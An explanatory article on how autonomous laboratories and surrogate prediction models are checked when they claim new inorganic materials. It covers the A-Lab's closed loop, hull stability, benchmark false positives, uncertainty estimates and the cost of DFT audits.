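# How autonomous laboratories verify AI-claimed scientific discoveries

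## What a self-driving laboratory is, and what it is asked to verify

In a self-driving laboratory, or autonomous laboratory, software uses the results of earlier experiments to choose each new one, and machines carry it out. Universities, national laboratories and companies run them in chemistry, biology and materials science. The case for them in materials science is that AI models and large-scale quantum-mechanical calculations now propose new solid compounds much faster than chemists can make them. In *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025) put the number of proposed inorganic crystals at more than ten times the number synthesized. Each proposal remains a prediction until somebody mixes the ingredients, heats them and examines the product.

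### One pass through the loop

The A-Lab, run by the University of California, Berkeley and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes inorganic compounds by solid-state synthesis. It mixes powdered ingredients, or precursors, and bakes them until they react. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported the lab's first campaign, whose results drew a dispute and later a correction. The paper describes the routine in enough detail to follow one compound through it, a calcium iron phosphate, CaFe₂P₂O₉.

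The routine begins with a target compound that the Materials Project, a public database of calculated material properties, lists as stable or very nearly so. A machine-learning model trained on 33,343 published recipes finds similar known compounds and uses their precursors to generate up to five initial recipes. Another model proposes a furnace temperature.

An automatic balance then dispenses the powders into a vial, and a centrifuge mixes them for nine minutes with ethanol and ten small ceramic balls. A pipette moves the slurry to a crucible, where it dries, and a robotic arm loads the crucible into one of four furnaces. After four hours at full temperature and a slow cooling, the machines grind the product, sift it onto a holder, flatten it and pass it to an X-ray diffractometer. In an eight-minute scan, the diffractometer records a pattern of peaks that reflects the crystal structures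 in the powder.

Software uses the peaks to estimate which compounds the powder contains and how much of each. If the target makes up more than half of the powder, the A-Lab counts the attempt as a success and stops. If not, an active-learning algorithm, which picks each experiment for the information or improvement it is likely to yield, plans another recipe. It first has the robots repeat the experiment with the same mixture at a temperature 300 °C lower to reveal the compounds that form along the way, then works out which pairs of ingredients reacted to make them.

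CaFe₂P₂O₉ was hard to make because two of these intermediates, FePO₄ and Ca₃(PO₄)₂, release only 8 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom when they react to form it, which is very little to drive a reaction. The algorithm found a route through a different intermediate, CaFe₃P₃O₁₃, which releases 77 meV per atom when it reacts with calcium oxide to form the target. The yield rose by about 70%.

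This cycle of proposing, running, measuring and choosing again, with no person deciding each step, is called the closed loop. People still do some of the work. Researchers picked the campaign's 57 targets from a computer-generated shortlist of 146, based on which precursors they could readily get. They also fill the powder bottles, wash the sample holders, analyse by hand the diffraction patterns that the software fits badly, and deal with breakdowns. Scientific American's 2026 feature *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes a rack jamming after midnight. The robots halt, a sleeping graduate student gets an alert, and the student logs in from bed to look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix it.

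### Automation and autonomy

A machine that weighs powders all night from a fixed script is automated, but a laboratory becomes autonomous when software reads the results and decides what to weigh next. Szymanski and colleagues make this distinction, as does King (2026) in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, reserving the term "self-driving laboratory" for systems that both select and interpret their experiments in a feedback loop.

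The distinction matters for verification because autonomous software can draw a wrong conclusion from good data and then act on it. A faulty automated balance produces bad samples, which a chemist may notice when looking at the data. In the A-Lab, the software stops searching for a better recipe once it judges that more than half of a sample is the target, and the result is counted as a success. One misread pattern can therefore both end the search too early and inflate the number of successes.

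Scales for grading autonomy differ. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026) sets out five levels modelled on those for self-driving cars. King uses six, numbered 0 to 5. King's level 3 is for systems that run a closed loop within a question and a set of experiments that people have fixed, which describes the A-Lab well. Level 5 is for systems that find important problems and invent methods by themselves. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) puts the A-Lab at its own level 5, full autonomy, on the ground that its loop runs "entirely independent of human supervision". That rating is too high, because people picked the targets and filled the bottles by hand. King also warns that a highly autonomous system may still produce trivial or incorrect work, so its reliability needs to be reported separately, whichever scale is used.

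The idea of a self-driving laboratory is older than the term. In the 1960s and 1970s, DENDRAL, a program at Stanford, inferred the structures of molecules from instrument data, though it could not order new measurements. In 1990, Jan Żytkow and colleagues became the first to give an AI system direct control of laboratory equipment. King and colleagues then built Adam, which by 2009 had formed hypotheses about yeast genes, run experiments to choose between them and revised their probabilities, and Eve, which did closed-loop screening for drugs in 2015. King regards Eve as the ancestor of today's self-driving laboratories, though he has a stake in that judgement because he helped build it. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* (Brown, Soni and colleagues, 2026) explains that materials science adopted these methods late because robots handle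 powders and slurries less easily than liquids. Its list of materials laboratories begins with ARES, which ran more than 600 experiments on growing carbon nanotubes (2016). The list also includes Ada, which worked on thin films for solar cells (2020), a roaming robot that ran 688 photocatalyst experiments in eight days (2020), and the A-Lab (2023). The newest systems are broader in scope. According to Scientific American, the company Ginkgo Bioworks connected an OpenAI agent to its robots for more than 36,000 protein-making reactions. *Self-Building Labs* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) describes a system that lays out and configures its own laboratory for a stated goal, whereas earlier systems could run only the procedures their engineers had prepared.

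### Crystals, phases and calculated energies

Bartel's *Review of computational approaches to predict the thermodynamic stability of inorganic solids* defines a crystal by its composition and its structure. Composition is which elements the crystal contains and in what proportions. Structure is how its atoms are arranged in a pattern that repeats through the solid. Crystals with the same composition but different structures, such as diamond and graphite, are called polymorphs.

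A phase is a solid with one crystal structure and one composition or range of compositions. The material that comes out of a furnace often contains several phases: the intended one, leftover precursors, and unwanted by-products.

In an ordered crystal, each position in the repeating pattern belongs to one element. In many real crystals, different elements share the same position at random, which is called site disorder. If their proportions can vary, so that one element gradually replaces another while the structure stays the same, the phase is a solid solution. Both are common. *Dis-GEN* (2025) counts almost 107,000 disordered entries in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, a large collection of experimentally determined structures, compared with about 122,500 ordered ones.

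Databases of calculated materials, by contrast, represent every compound as perfectly ordered, because, as Szymanski and colleagues note, the calculations cannot represent a fraction of an atom. A prediction can therefore describe an ordered compound when the real material of the same composition is disordered. *Guided Diffusion for the Discovery of New Superconductors* (2025) describes samples that researchers made to test ordered three-element compounds proposed by an AI model. Several of the diffraction patterns lacked the peaks that the predicted ordering should have produced, and simple disordered alloys fitted those patterns better.

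Nearly all these predictions rely on density functional theory (DFT), the standard quantum-mechanical method for calculating a material's energy from the arrangement of its atoms. DFT is slow. Lookman, Liu and Gao (2026) write in *Materials Informatics* that in its early decades a single structure took hours on a supercomputer, which limited how many compounds researchers could screen.

A surrogate model, a fast learned model that stands in for a slow calculation or experiment, gets around this. Learned interatomic potentials, now common, are surrogates for DFT that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one. According to *ILMlip* (2026), they come close to the accuracy of the method they learned from, the computation they need grows in principle only in proportion to the number of atoms, and "universal" ones cover most of the periodic table. Tadge, Sanz Rodrigo and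 Crovetto (2026), in *Rapid estimation of synthesizability windows of inorganic materials from first principles*, used one to calculate how a crystal's atoms vibrate in a few minutes on a standard computing node, a calculation that takes a notoriously large amount of computation in DFT. Learned models also produced the large collections of predicted crystals, such as Google DeepMind's GNoME. However, a model that learned from DFT reproduces DFT's errors and cannot correct them.

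### Energy above the hull

A compound is stable if no other arrangement of its atoms has a lower energy, so its stability can't be judged from its energy alone.

If the pure elements A and B are each assigned an energy of 0, a compound AB whose formation releases 1.0 eV per atom has an energy of −1.0 eV per atom. Now a model proposes a new compound, A₃B. Its four atoms could instead split into two atoms of pure A, at 0, and one unit of AB, whose two atoms are at −1.0 eV each. The total is −2.0 eV, or −0.5 eV per atom, so A₃B must have a lower energy than this to be stable against the split. If the model predicts −0.45 eV per atom for A₃B, its energy is 0.05 eV per atom too high.

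A graph of energy per atom against the share of B gives the same answer. Pure A lies at 0% and AB at 50%, so the straight line between them passes through −0.5 at 25%, the composition of A₃B. The lowest set of such lines, joining the most stable phases, is the convex hull. A compound's height above it, called its energy above the hull, is the energy per atom the compound could release by splitting into the most stable competing phases. A compound with zero energy above the hull is predicted to be stable.

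The A₃B in the example is much lower in energy than its elements but still unstable against competing compounds. This is common. Bartel reports that 46,582 of 85,014 compounds in the Materials Project are lower in energy than their elements but not than the compounds that compete with them. *aflow++* (2022) equates room temperature with about 25 meV, so a compound within that distance of the hull may well stabilise at room temperature. The A₃B in the example is 0.05 eV above the hull, twice that distance.

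A compound calculated to be exactly zero eV above the hull may still be impossible to make. One reason is that the calculated energies are wrong by amounts that matter. Tadge and colleagues compared DFT energies of formation with measured ones for several families of simple compounds. The average errors were 0.15 to 0.24 eV per atom. A fitted correction reduced them to between 0.055 and 0.073, still more than the 0.05 at issue for A₃B. The errors partly cancel when the competing compounds are chemically alike. Bartel cites an average error of 0.024 eV per atom for 135 reactions between oxides. But they don't always cancel. DFT puts LaMnO₃, an oxide that chemists routinely make, 0.12 eV per atom above the hull. This error made La₅Mn₅O₁₆ look stable, but every time the A-Lab tried to make it, the result was LaMnO₃.

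The hull also includes only the phases that someone has calculated. *Computational Investigation of Inverse-Heusler compounds for Spintronics Applications* (2017) makes this point about its own predictions. Suppose the model had put A₃B at −0.55, on the hull, but the database was missing a real compound, A₂B, at −0.8. Adding A₂B lowers the hull at A₃B to −0.6, so A₃B, which had appeared stable, is 0.05 above the hull.

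These calculations also leave out temperature. *Phase Diagrams (PDs)*, the Materials Project's guide to them, specifies absolute zero and zero pressure, which are not the conditions in a furnace. Heat can favour phases that look unstable at absolute zero. The vanadium oxides V₃O₅ and V₆O₁₁ lie 0.08 and 0.05 eV per atom above the hull, yet chemists have made both. Cu₃P lies 0.027 eV per atom above it and often forms more easily than CuP₂. Tadge and colleagues, who give these examples, find conditions where all three compounds above the hull are stable once they include temperature and gas pressure.

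Finally, the reaction must be able to proceed at a workable speed. *In the age of big data and AI* (2026) lists this condition, called kinetic accessibility, alongside stability and synthesis conditions as the factors that decide whether a solid can be made. The calcium iron phosphate shows how much this depends on the recipe, since its energy above the hull was the same on the poor route and the good one. *Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction* (2026) adds that a compound that cannot be made by solid-state synthesis may form readily from solution. A failed attempt in one laboratory is therefore weak evidence that a compound cannot exist.

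Distance from the hull is useful for a first screening of candidate compounds but a poor basis for the final selection. Prein and colleagues tested the rule of thumb that any compound within 0.05 eV per atom of the hull can be made, using database records of which compounds people had made. The rule passed 80% of the compounds that had been made, but only 53% of all the compounds it passed had a record of synthesis. Some of the others may be makeable but untried, so 53% understates how often the rule is right when it passes a compound.

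### The claims inside the word "discovery"

A press release about a new material may refer to a computer prediction or to a physical sample. The word "discovery" is used for at least six different claims, which can be roughly ranked.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Predicted stable | A DFT energy on or very near a hull that includes the known competitors. A surrogate model's figure is a forecast of that energy. |
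| Made | A recorded recipe and a solid product, with measured signs of the target and an estimate of how much of the product it is. |
| Correctly identified | Measurements that the claimed structure and composition explain, and that known phases, disordered ones included, do not explain equally well. |
| New to science | A search of experimental databases and the literature for the same phase, including disordered versions and near-identical structures. |
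| Useful | A property measured in the material as made, compared with existing materials under the same conditions. |
| Reproduced elsewhere | Another laboratory makes and identifies the compound with its own ingredients, instruments and analysis. |

These claims do not have to be met in order. Cu₃P is an ordinary compound that would fail a strict test of predicted stability, and plenty of useful materials are not new. But evidence for one claim does not establish the next, even when robots produce it. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) uses the A-Lab as an example to argue that a robotic laboratory can produce real experimental evidence, but that the claim of discovery still depends on how people classify the product, compare it with earlier records and submit it to outside experts. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends that researchers state plainly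 whether each study reports a design, a material, a measured property or a confirmed claim.

"Made" and "correctly identified" are the easiest to confuse, because the only way to tell what a laboratory has made is to measure it. Szymanski and colleagues rechecked the A-Lab's diffraction patterns by hand to see whether any known phase explained the peaks as well as the target did. Where one did, they called the result inconclusive, even though the synthesis had yielded a product.

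Site disorder can make a known material look new. *A Comprehensive Survey of Crystal Structural Prototypes* (2026) points out that researchers have counted predicted ordered structures as new materials when they correspond to known disordered phases. Absence from a model's training data doesn't establish novelty either. The A-Lab's targets were absent from the training data for its recipe models, which is a sensible condition for testing those models, but chemists had already reported the same or closely related compositions for many of them.

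Showing that a material is useful requires testing the finished material. *Generative and multimodal AI for materials prediction and design* (2026) gives the example of a steel with an untried composition. The composition is new, but the steel offers something physically new only if a processed piece of it combines strength and ductility in a way that existing steels do not. A calculation on an idealised structure cannot establish that, and a single convenient measurement is not always enough either. One robotic search for battery electrolytes optimised conductivity, but *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* notes that conductivity is not the same as battery performance, so the researchers then had to build and test actual cells.

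King wants results to be reproduced independently across laboratories and implementations. A second run on the same platform uses the same instruments and software, so it may repeat the same mistakes.

Prein and colleagues started with 4.4 million predicted structures. They cut these to about 500 by using a learned score for how makeable each compound looked and by excluding platinum-group, toxic and non-oxide compounds. A language model then searched the web for signs that anyone had made these before, and experts removed implausible ones, which left 80. The team tried to make 24 of them in a furnace. Eight samples stuck to their crucibles so firmly that nobody could analyse them. Seven of the other 16 matched the target. The paper reports this as a success rate of 44%, but it is 29% of all 24 attempts. Two more samples had the right composition but a different structure.

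The team then checked these nine products for novelty. Three were nearly identical to compounds that the Materials Project already listed as synthesized. Three others had similar structures on record, mostly in the experimental database, although the Materials Project had marked the compounds as purely theoretical. The remaining three were Nd₃BTeO₉, Eu₂WO₆ and Y₂MnFeO₆. Another group had published a synthesis of Nd₃BTeO₉, without a structure file. The Eu₂WO₆ sample did not have the predicted structure. The Y₂MnFeO₆ sample did, but the target phase made up 3.3% of it and the rest consisted of two known structures of the same composition, which is weak evidence for a new compound. Prein and colleagues count one completely novel compound among their seven matches, which by elimination must be Y₂MnFeO₆.

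## Detecting when a prediction model is outside its range

Prein and colleagues discarded almost all of their predicted structures before any synthesis. Discarding that many depends on surrogate models, which are most accurate on inputs that resemble their training data. An input unlike that data is out of distribution, and the accuracy researchers measured on other inputs may not hold for it. A search for new materials leads to such inputs because researchers seldom want a compound very similar to known ones. They also select the candidates with the most extreme predictions, which adds an error even when every candidate is well within the model's range.

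### The selection effect

Suppose 1,000 candidates have the same true energy above the hull, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 30 meV per atom. The search picks the candidate with the lowest prediction. On average, the lowest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies 3.24 standard deviations below the mean, so the chosen candidate's predicted energy is too low by an average of 3.24 × 30 ≈ 97 meV per atom. With 10 candidates the average error would be 46 meV per atom, and with a million about 146. A bigger search makes the top prediction more misleading, even though the model is the same and its average error over all the candidates is still zero.

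Because real candidates differ in their true energies, only part of a candidate's apparent lead over the rest is error. If the true energies have a standard deviation s and the errors a standard deviation σ, that part is on average a fraction σ²/(s² + σ²) of the lead. With s at 60 meV and σ at 30 meV, the fraction is a fifth. The best of 1,000 candidates then looks about 217 meV better than average, and about 43 meV of that is error. But if an earlier screen has left only candidates of nearly equal quality, almost the whole lead is error. A laboratory could subtract the expected error if it knew σ, but it doesn't know σ outside the model's range.

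### Low average error, many false positives

*A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) introduced Matbench Discovery, a benchmark that imitates a screening campaign. Models train on Materials Project calculations and then predict the stability of about 215,000 crystals that other researchers generated by swapping elements in known structures. Each model receives the crystals unrelaxed, before DFT has moved their atoms to the positions of lowest energy. A crystal counts as stable if its DFT energy is on or below the hull of the Materials Project's compounds. About 33,000 of the crystals, or 15%, meet this test.

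The candidates cluster near the stability boundary, where an error of a few hundredths of an electronvolt is enough to misclassify a crystal. Riebesell and colleagues coined the term "triangle of peril" for the zone where a model's average error exceeds the distance to the boundary. M3GNet, a learned potential from 2022, had an average error of 75 meV per atom, and 56% of the crystals it predicted to be stable were false positives. A lower average error doesn't guarantee fewer false positives. A modified version of CGCNN, an older model, had a lower average error than the original (113 meV instead of 138), but its precision, the share of its "stable" predictions that were right, was 39% instead of 44%.

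All the models in the first comparison also overestimated the number of stable crystals, the worst by 133%. Riebesell and colleagues suspect this is because stable compounds are unusually common in the training data.

Newer models do far better. In late November 2026, the top model on the Matbench Discovery leaderboard, DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT, had an average error of 17 meV per atom and a precision of 93.1%. Its F1 score, which combines precision with recall (the share of stable crystals that the model finds), was 0.935. But precision depends on how common stable crystals are among the candidates. In Matbench Discovery's *Crystal Stability Prediction Metrics*, eSEN-30M-OAM, a strong model from 2025, correctly classifies 92.3% of stable crystals and 98.7% of unstable ones. When 15% of candidates are stable, its precision is 93%. At the same rates, precision would fall to 42% if one candidate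 in 100 were stable, and to 7% if one in 1,000 were.

A laboratory with a small budget can avoid most of this problem by testing only the top of the list. Among the 10,000 crystals that one leading model in the first comparison ranked as most stable, about 97% were stable. These crystals have the lowest predicted energies relative to the hull, so an error seldom changes whether they are classified as stable, although the selection effect still exaggerates how stable they are. The benchmark also counts somewhat too many crystals as stable, as Riebesell and colleagues acknowledge, because it doesn't compare the test crystals' stability with one another.

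### Softening

*Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning* (Deng, Choi and colleagues, 2024) compared three widely used potentials with DFT on surfaces, defects, mixed oxides, vibrations and ions moving through crystals. The potentials mostly underestimated the energies and forces. To measure the effect, the researchers simulated 1,000 compounds at 1,000 K, took ten distorted snapshots of each, and fitted a line to the predicted forces plotted against the DFT forces. A slope of 1 would mean no systematic error. For more than 90% of the compounds, the slope was below 1 in all three potentials.

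These potentials made the slopes around each energy minimum too gentle because they were trained on DFT relaxations, which mostly sample arrangements near a minimum. This error can create false positives in discovery. In mixtures of magnesium oxide and calcium oxide, all three potentials underestimated the energy cost of mixing, so they would predict that the two oxides dissolve in each other more readily than DFT indicates.

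Because the error is so regular, Deng and colleagues could remove much of it with a linear correction based on a single DFT calculation. Better training data also helps. In *Open Materials 2024 (OMat24) Inorganic Materials Dataset and Models*, Barroso-Luque, Shuaibi and colleagues (2024) released 118 million DFT calculations, many of them on deliberately distorted crystals. Models trained on these alone showed little or no softening, but fine-tuning them on relaxation data, the step that prepares them for the benchmark, brought some of it back. Larger models also show less softening. *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation* (2026) reports that its largest models predict 98% of the DFT force on distorted structures and a small one only 86%, so a laboratory that chooses a small model for speed may still have the problem.

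### Warnings from the model itself

The most common warning sign is disagreement within an ensemble, a set of copies of a model trained from different random starts or on different samples of the data. If copy m predicts an energy Eₘ and the average of the M copies is Ē, their disagreement is σ² = Σ(Eₘ − Ē)²/(M − 1). A large σ² is a good reason to doubt the prediction, but a small one is weak evidence of accuracy because σ² leaves out any error the copies share. A copy's expected squared error is the variance between copies plus the square of that shared error. For example, copies trained on the same relaxations can agree closely while all predicting an energy surface that is too soft.

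Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026), in *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, tested four copies of a potential for molecules on 3.76 million molecules outside its training data. The rank correlation between the spread of the copies' predictions and the actual error was 0.229, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When they labelled the half with the wider spread unreliable and the rest reliable, 57.6% of the labels were right. Calling every molecule reliable would have scored 60%, because only 40% were unreliable, but a slightly fairer baseline is random labelling in equal halves, which would have scored 50%. Their own alternative, a small classifier that uses one model's internal features, scored 71.6%. They also cite work by Kurniawan and others in which ensemble spread levelled off or shrank as errors grew outside the training range. Averaging the copies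 also adds little accuracy. In *ILMlip*, a committee of five raised the F1 score by 0.009 but needed five times the computation.

A Gaussian process, a model often used to choose experiments, calculates an uncertainty for each prediction. It uses a kernel k, a function that sets how strongly the values at two points are expected to vary together. The variance at a new point x is k(x,x) − kₓᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹kₓ, where kₓ contains the kernel values between x and the training points, K contains those among the training points, and σₙ² is the variance of the measurement noise. With one noiseless training point and a prior standard deviation of 100 meV, the prediction for a new compound has an uncertainty of 44 meV if its correlation with the known one is 0.9. If the correlation is 0.1, the uncertainty is 99.5 meV, so the measurement barely reduces it.

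Once the kernel is fixed, the measured values do not enter this formula. If the kernel treats two compounds as nearly identical because their description leaves out magnetism, for example, the Gaussian process will give a wrong prediction for the second with low uncertainty. The calculation also takes a lot of computing power with large training sets, which is why the big universal potentials rarely use it.

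The Mahalanobis distance instead measures how unusual an input looks. A neural network first turns each atom's surroundings into a list of numbers z, called internal features, and then predicts an energy from them. If the features of the training data have mean μ and covariance Σ, the distance is d = √[(z − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ)], which measures how far z lies from the mean relative to the normal spread in that direction. The distance assumes that the training data form a single, roughly elliptical cloud, and using it as an alarm also assumes that errors grow with distance from that cloud.

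*Diagnostic Accuracy Is Not Deployment Value* (Sevi and Laulainen, 2026) tested that second assumption on three potentials, MACE-MP, Orb V3 and CHGNet. Its version of the distance separated 300 four-element GNoME structures from 1,225 familiar Materials Project structures almost perfectly. The AUROC, the chance that a random GNoME structure has a larger distance than a random Materials Project structure, was 0.995 for MACE-MP, 0.998 for Orb V3 and 1.000 for CHGNet. But the rank correlation between distance and the size of the error was only +0.32 for MACE-MP and +0.16 for CHGNet, and it was −0.10 for Orb V3, where structures with larger distances tended to have slightly smaller errors.

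The score helped somewhat in choosing which systems to check. Sevi and Laulainen grouped candidates into chemical systems by the elements they contained. They called a potential unsafe in a system if it ordered fewer than 75% of the candidate pairs correctly by energy. Five of the 105 combinations of potential and system were unsafe. Checking the ten systems with the highest average novelty, out of 35, would have found three of the five, compared with an average of 1.4 for ten systems chosen at random. The other two were in the manganese–sodium–oxygen system, which ranked only 24th for novelty. Familiar chemistry can still be hard to predict, and distance from the training data doesn't detect such cases.

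Schmid, Setzer and Scheurer (2026), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training*, tried to learn the link between features and errors instead of assuming it. They trained small add-on models on large materials datasets to estimate a potential's errors, then tested these models on seven unseen datasets of molecules sticking to surfaces. The rank correlation between estimated and actual error was 0.76 in the best case and negative in others. With richer features and more training data, the number of datasets with a negative correlation fell from three or four to one for each of the three methods they tried. The models ranked errors much better than they estimated their size. On a scale where 0 is perfect calibration and 0.5 is the worst possible, some models averaged above 0.35 outside their training domain, compared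 with about 0.1 or less inside it. Such a model can help researchers decide which predictions to check first, but its error bars are not safe to rely on outside its training domain.

### Why a guaranteed interval fails for the chosen candidate

Conformal prediction turns any uncertainty estimate into an interval with guaranteed coverage. It takes compounds with known values that the model was not trained on and calculates rᵢ = |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|/uᵢ for each, where y is the known value, ŷ the prediction and u the estimated uncertainty. For 90% coverage with 99 such compounds, q is the 90th smallest ratio. The interval ŷ ± q·u for a new compound then contains the true value with a probability of at least 90%, however the errors are distributed.

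The guarantee requires exchangeable data, meaning that the new compound could equally well have been any of the calibration compounds. A closed loop breaks this condition because it picks each compound based on its prediction. In the example of 1,000 equal candidates, a 90% interval would be about ±49 meV and would contain the true value for about 900 of them. But the laboratory makes the winner, whose prediction is off by 97 meV on average, so the interval for that compound would almost always miss the true value. Reweighting the calibration compounds can restore the guarantee, but only if the laboratory knows the probability with which its software would have picked each one and every relevant compound had some chance of being picked.

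### Comparing different models

Potentials with different designs and training data should make different mistakes, so a laboratory can compare their energies or their rankings of candidates. Rankings can be compared with Kendall's tau, τ = (C − D)/(C + D), where C is the number of candidate pairs that two potentials put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders. In the first Matbench Discovery comparison, all the learned potentials were wrong in only 4% of cases. The method fails when the potentials share a source of error, which happens often because most of them are trained on overlapping collections of DFT calculations.

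In *MLIP Detective*, Okuno, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2026) use language-model agents to search for disagreements between machine-learned interatomic potentials. One agent studies benchmark results, proposes a way one potential might fail and records its prediction. Other agents use that potential and three others to run simulations that need little computation, then look for disagreements and violations of physical rules. A human expert receives the strongest case, with the code and input files needed to check it.

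The potential under inspection, MACE-MPA-0, gave some atoms and molecules a higher energy when bound to a metal surface than when separated from it. This happened in 27 of 40 combinations of certain metals with molecules containing oxygen or fluorine, and in none of 72 other combinations. The agents traced the error to training data that mixed two kinds of DFT calculation, one of which applies an extra correction only to those combinations. Other researchers had already reported the flaw, so this was a rediscovery, and their reports may have been in the language model's training data.

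An earlier prototype found a false barrier in the same potential. For carbon monoxide on copper, MACE-MPA-0 matched the measured binding energy to within 0.04 eV, and the benchmark tests only that energy. But it predicted a barrier of 0.208 eV along the molecule's path away from the surface, where DFT gives 0.022 eV. These cases show that an active search can find failures that a good benchmark score does not reveal. They do not provide a false-alarm rate or an estimate of how many failures the agents missed.

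*Proof-Carrying Materials* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) claims that CHGNet, used alone as a filter, misses 93% of the compounds that DFT finds stable, a recall of 0.07. But Riebesell and colleagues measured a recall of 0.758 for CHGNet on the same collection of crystals, and a second test in *Proof-Carrying Materials* gives 0.676.

Much of the paper's evidence comes from artificial structures. Basu and Chakraborty placed atoms at positions derived from the golden ratio, without regard to chemistry, and counted a failure when the predicted force on an atom exceeded 50 eV per ångström. But a huge force can be correct for such an arrangement. For one copper–zinc structure, DFT gave 557 eV per ångström and CHGNet gave 36, so CHGNet passed the test despite its large error, and a perfect model would have failed. The paper's model for predicting failures was trained using the same threshold, so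 it has the same problem. Basu and Chakraborty say that their stability verdicts come from relaxed crystals, but then the recall should be close to the benchmark's. The 93% figure is not a credible estimate of what a CHGNet screen would miss. Two narrower findings are more credible. On 18 of these structures, DFT forces were larger than CHGNet's by a median factor of 11.6, an extreme form of softening, and the forces from three different potentials hardly correlated with one another.

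### Spot checks with DFT

A laboratory can also estimate the surrogate's bias by running DFT on n randomly chosen candidates and averaging the differences between the DFT results and the surrogate's predictions. If the differences have a standard deviation s, the average is uncertain by s/√n, so ten checks with an s of 30 meV estimate the bias to within about 10 meV. Detecting rare failures takes more checks. If 30 random checks turn up no serious error, up to about 10% of the candidates could still have one, at 95% confidence.

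The check is informative only if its DFT calculations use the same settings as the surrogate's training data, because DFT results depend on those settings. Hart and Pursley (2026), in *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?*, found that three DFT databases disagree about the same metallic crystals. The median difference was 6 to 8 meV per atom, and a few very large differences raised the average to 16 to 30. The Materials Project differed from one of these databases, AFLOW, by a median of 18. A surrogate's apparent error of 10 meV may therefore come from a mismatch in DFT settings.

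A DFT relaxation also needs the right starting structure, because it moves atoms to the nearest energy minimum. If the surrogate has placed them near the wrong minimum, DFT may leave them there. *Multi-fidelity Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials for Charged Point Defects* (2026) reports this problem for a missing antimony atom in Sb₂Se₃. DFT relaxations that started from the structures two potentials preferred could not reliably correct the potentials' mistakes. This was a hard case for those potentials because they ignore electric charge, and ordinary crystals should cause less trouble.

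### Whether a warning saves any work

Obtaining a warning can require the laboratory to run calculations, so Sevi and Laulainen also measured the share of DFT calculations that a screen avoids while still finding a required share of the compounds within 25 meV per atom of the hull. Their main test uses 1,147 Materials Project structures in 15 chemical systems, so one percentage point is about 11 calculations. In each system, a potential ranks the candidates by predicted formation energy, and the top-ranked fraction goes to DFT.

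They first spent ten DFT calculations per system on correcting the potential's energies. Adding the same amount to every energy in a system cannot change the order within it, so the savings did not change, even though the share of candidate pairs in the right order, pooled across all systems, rose by about 1.5 points. A separate correction for each element improved that share most, by 3.2 points for MACE-MP and 3.5 for Orb V3, but reduced the savings at 95% recall by 3.3 and 2.2 points. Fitting a straight line reduced the savings by 3.7 points for both potentials, entirely because about 2% of the lines sloped the wrong way and reversed the ranking. None of these savings figures subtract the ten DFT calculations spent on each system.

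They then used the ten calculations instead to audit the potential, checking whether it ranked ten random candidates correctly. If it fails for a system, they run DFT on all of that system's candidates. The audit worked well as a diagnosis, catching about 85% of unsafe combinations and wrongly flagging 0.9% of safe ones. The table gives the change in savings, in percentage points, after accounting for the audit's calculations. "On average" means that the screen's mean recall over 200 random audits met the requirement, and "reliably" means that its recall met the requirement in at least 95% of them.

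| Required recall | Reached | MACE-MP | Orb V3 | CHGNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | on average | −3.3 | −4.1 | −3.8 |
| 90% | reliably | −6.4 | −6.4 | −4.8 |
| 95% | on average | +3.1 | +1.6 | −0.8 |
| 95% | reliably | −2.0 | −4.5 | −1.6 |

The results range from saving about 36 calculations to adding about 73. The laboratory runs an audit in every system, but only one of the 15, manganese–sodium–oxygen, contained an unsafe combination.

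Ranking the candidates by predicted energy above the hull, instead of by formation energy, produced a much larger gain. At 95% recall, it raised the share of calculations saved from 27.3% to 42.6% for MACE-MP and from 24.5% to 44.2% for CHGNet. Predicting formation energy perfectly would hardly have improved on MACE-MP's 27.3%, since DFT's own formation energies would have saved 27.4%. When candidates were ranked by energy above the hull, the audit's one clear gain, for MACE-MP at 95% recall, became a loss of 9.1 points.

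Sevi and Laulainen also used the audit to choose between MACE-MP and CHGNet for each system. Under the hull ranking, always knowing the better potential without running any audit calculations would have gained 4.1 points at 95% recall. Ten calculations per system identified the better potential 75% of the time, but counting those calculations turned the gain into a loss of 1.8 points. Two calculations per system identified it only 56% of the time.

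A larger, preregistered test covered 250 other systems and all three potentials. Disagreement between the potentials' rankings, which requires no DFT calculations to measure, predicted where switching potentials would help, with a correlation of 0.22 at 95% recall. But running audits only in those systems had no detectable effect on the savings, which changed by −0.04 points (95% interval −1.72 to +2.47).

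The study is retrospective and sets the fraction of candidates to keep from DFT results that a real laboratory would not yet have. Five systems contain 78% of the candidates in the main test, and weighting every system equally turns the audit's gain for MACE-MP into a loss of 13 points. The candidates also come from the database used to train MACE-MP and CHGNet, so there was little unfamiliar chemistry to detect. When Sevi and Laulainen copied the manganese–sodium–oxygen system until 39% of systems were unsafe, the audit gained 5.2 points for MACE-MP at 90% recall. A search far from known chemistry may resemble that case more closely. The study also counts only DFT calculations, although a warning that prevents a wasted week in the laboratory is worth more than one that prevents a wasted calculation.

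### The experiment as detector

None of these methods can catch an error that the prediction model shares with DFT, such as the one that made La₅Mn₅O₁₆ look stable. Detecting such an error requires an experiment.

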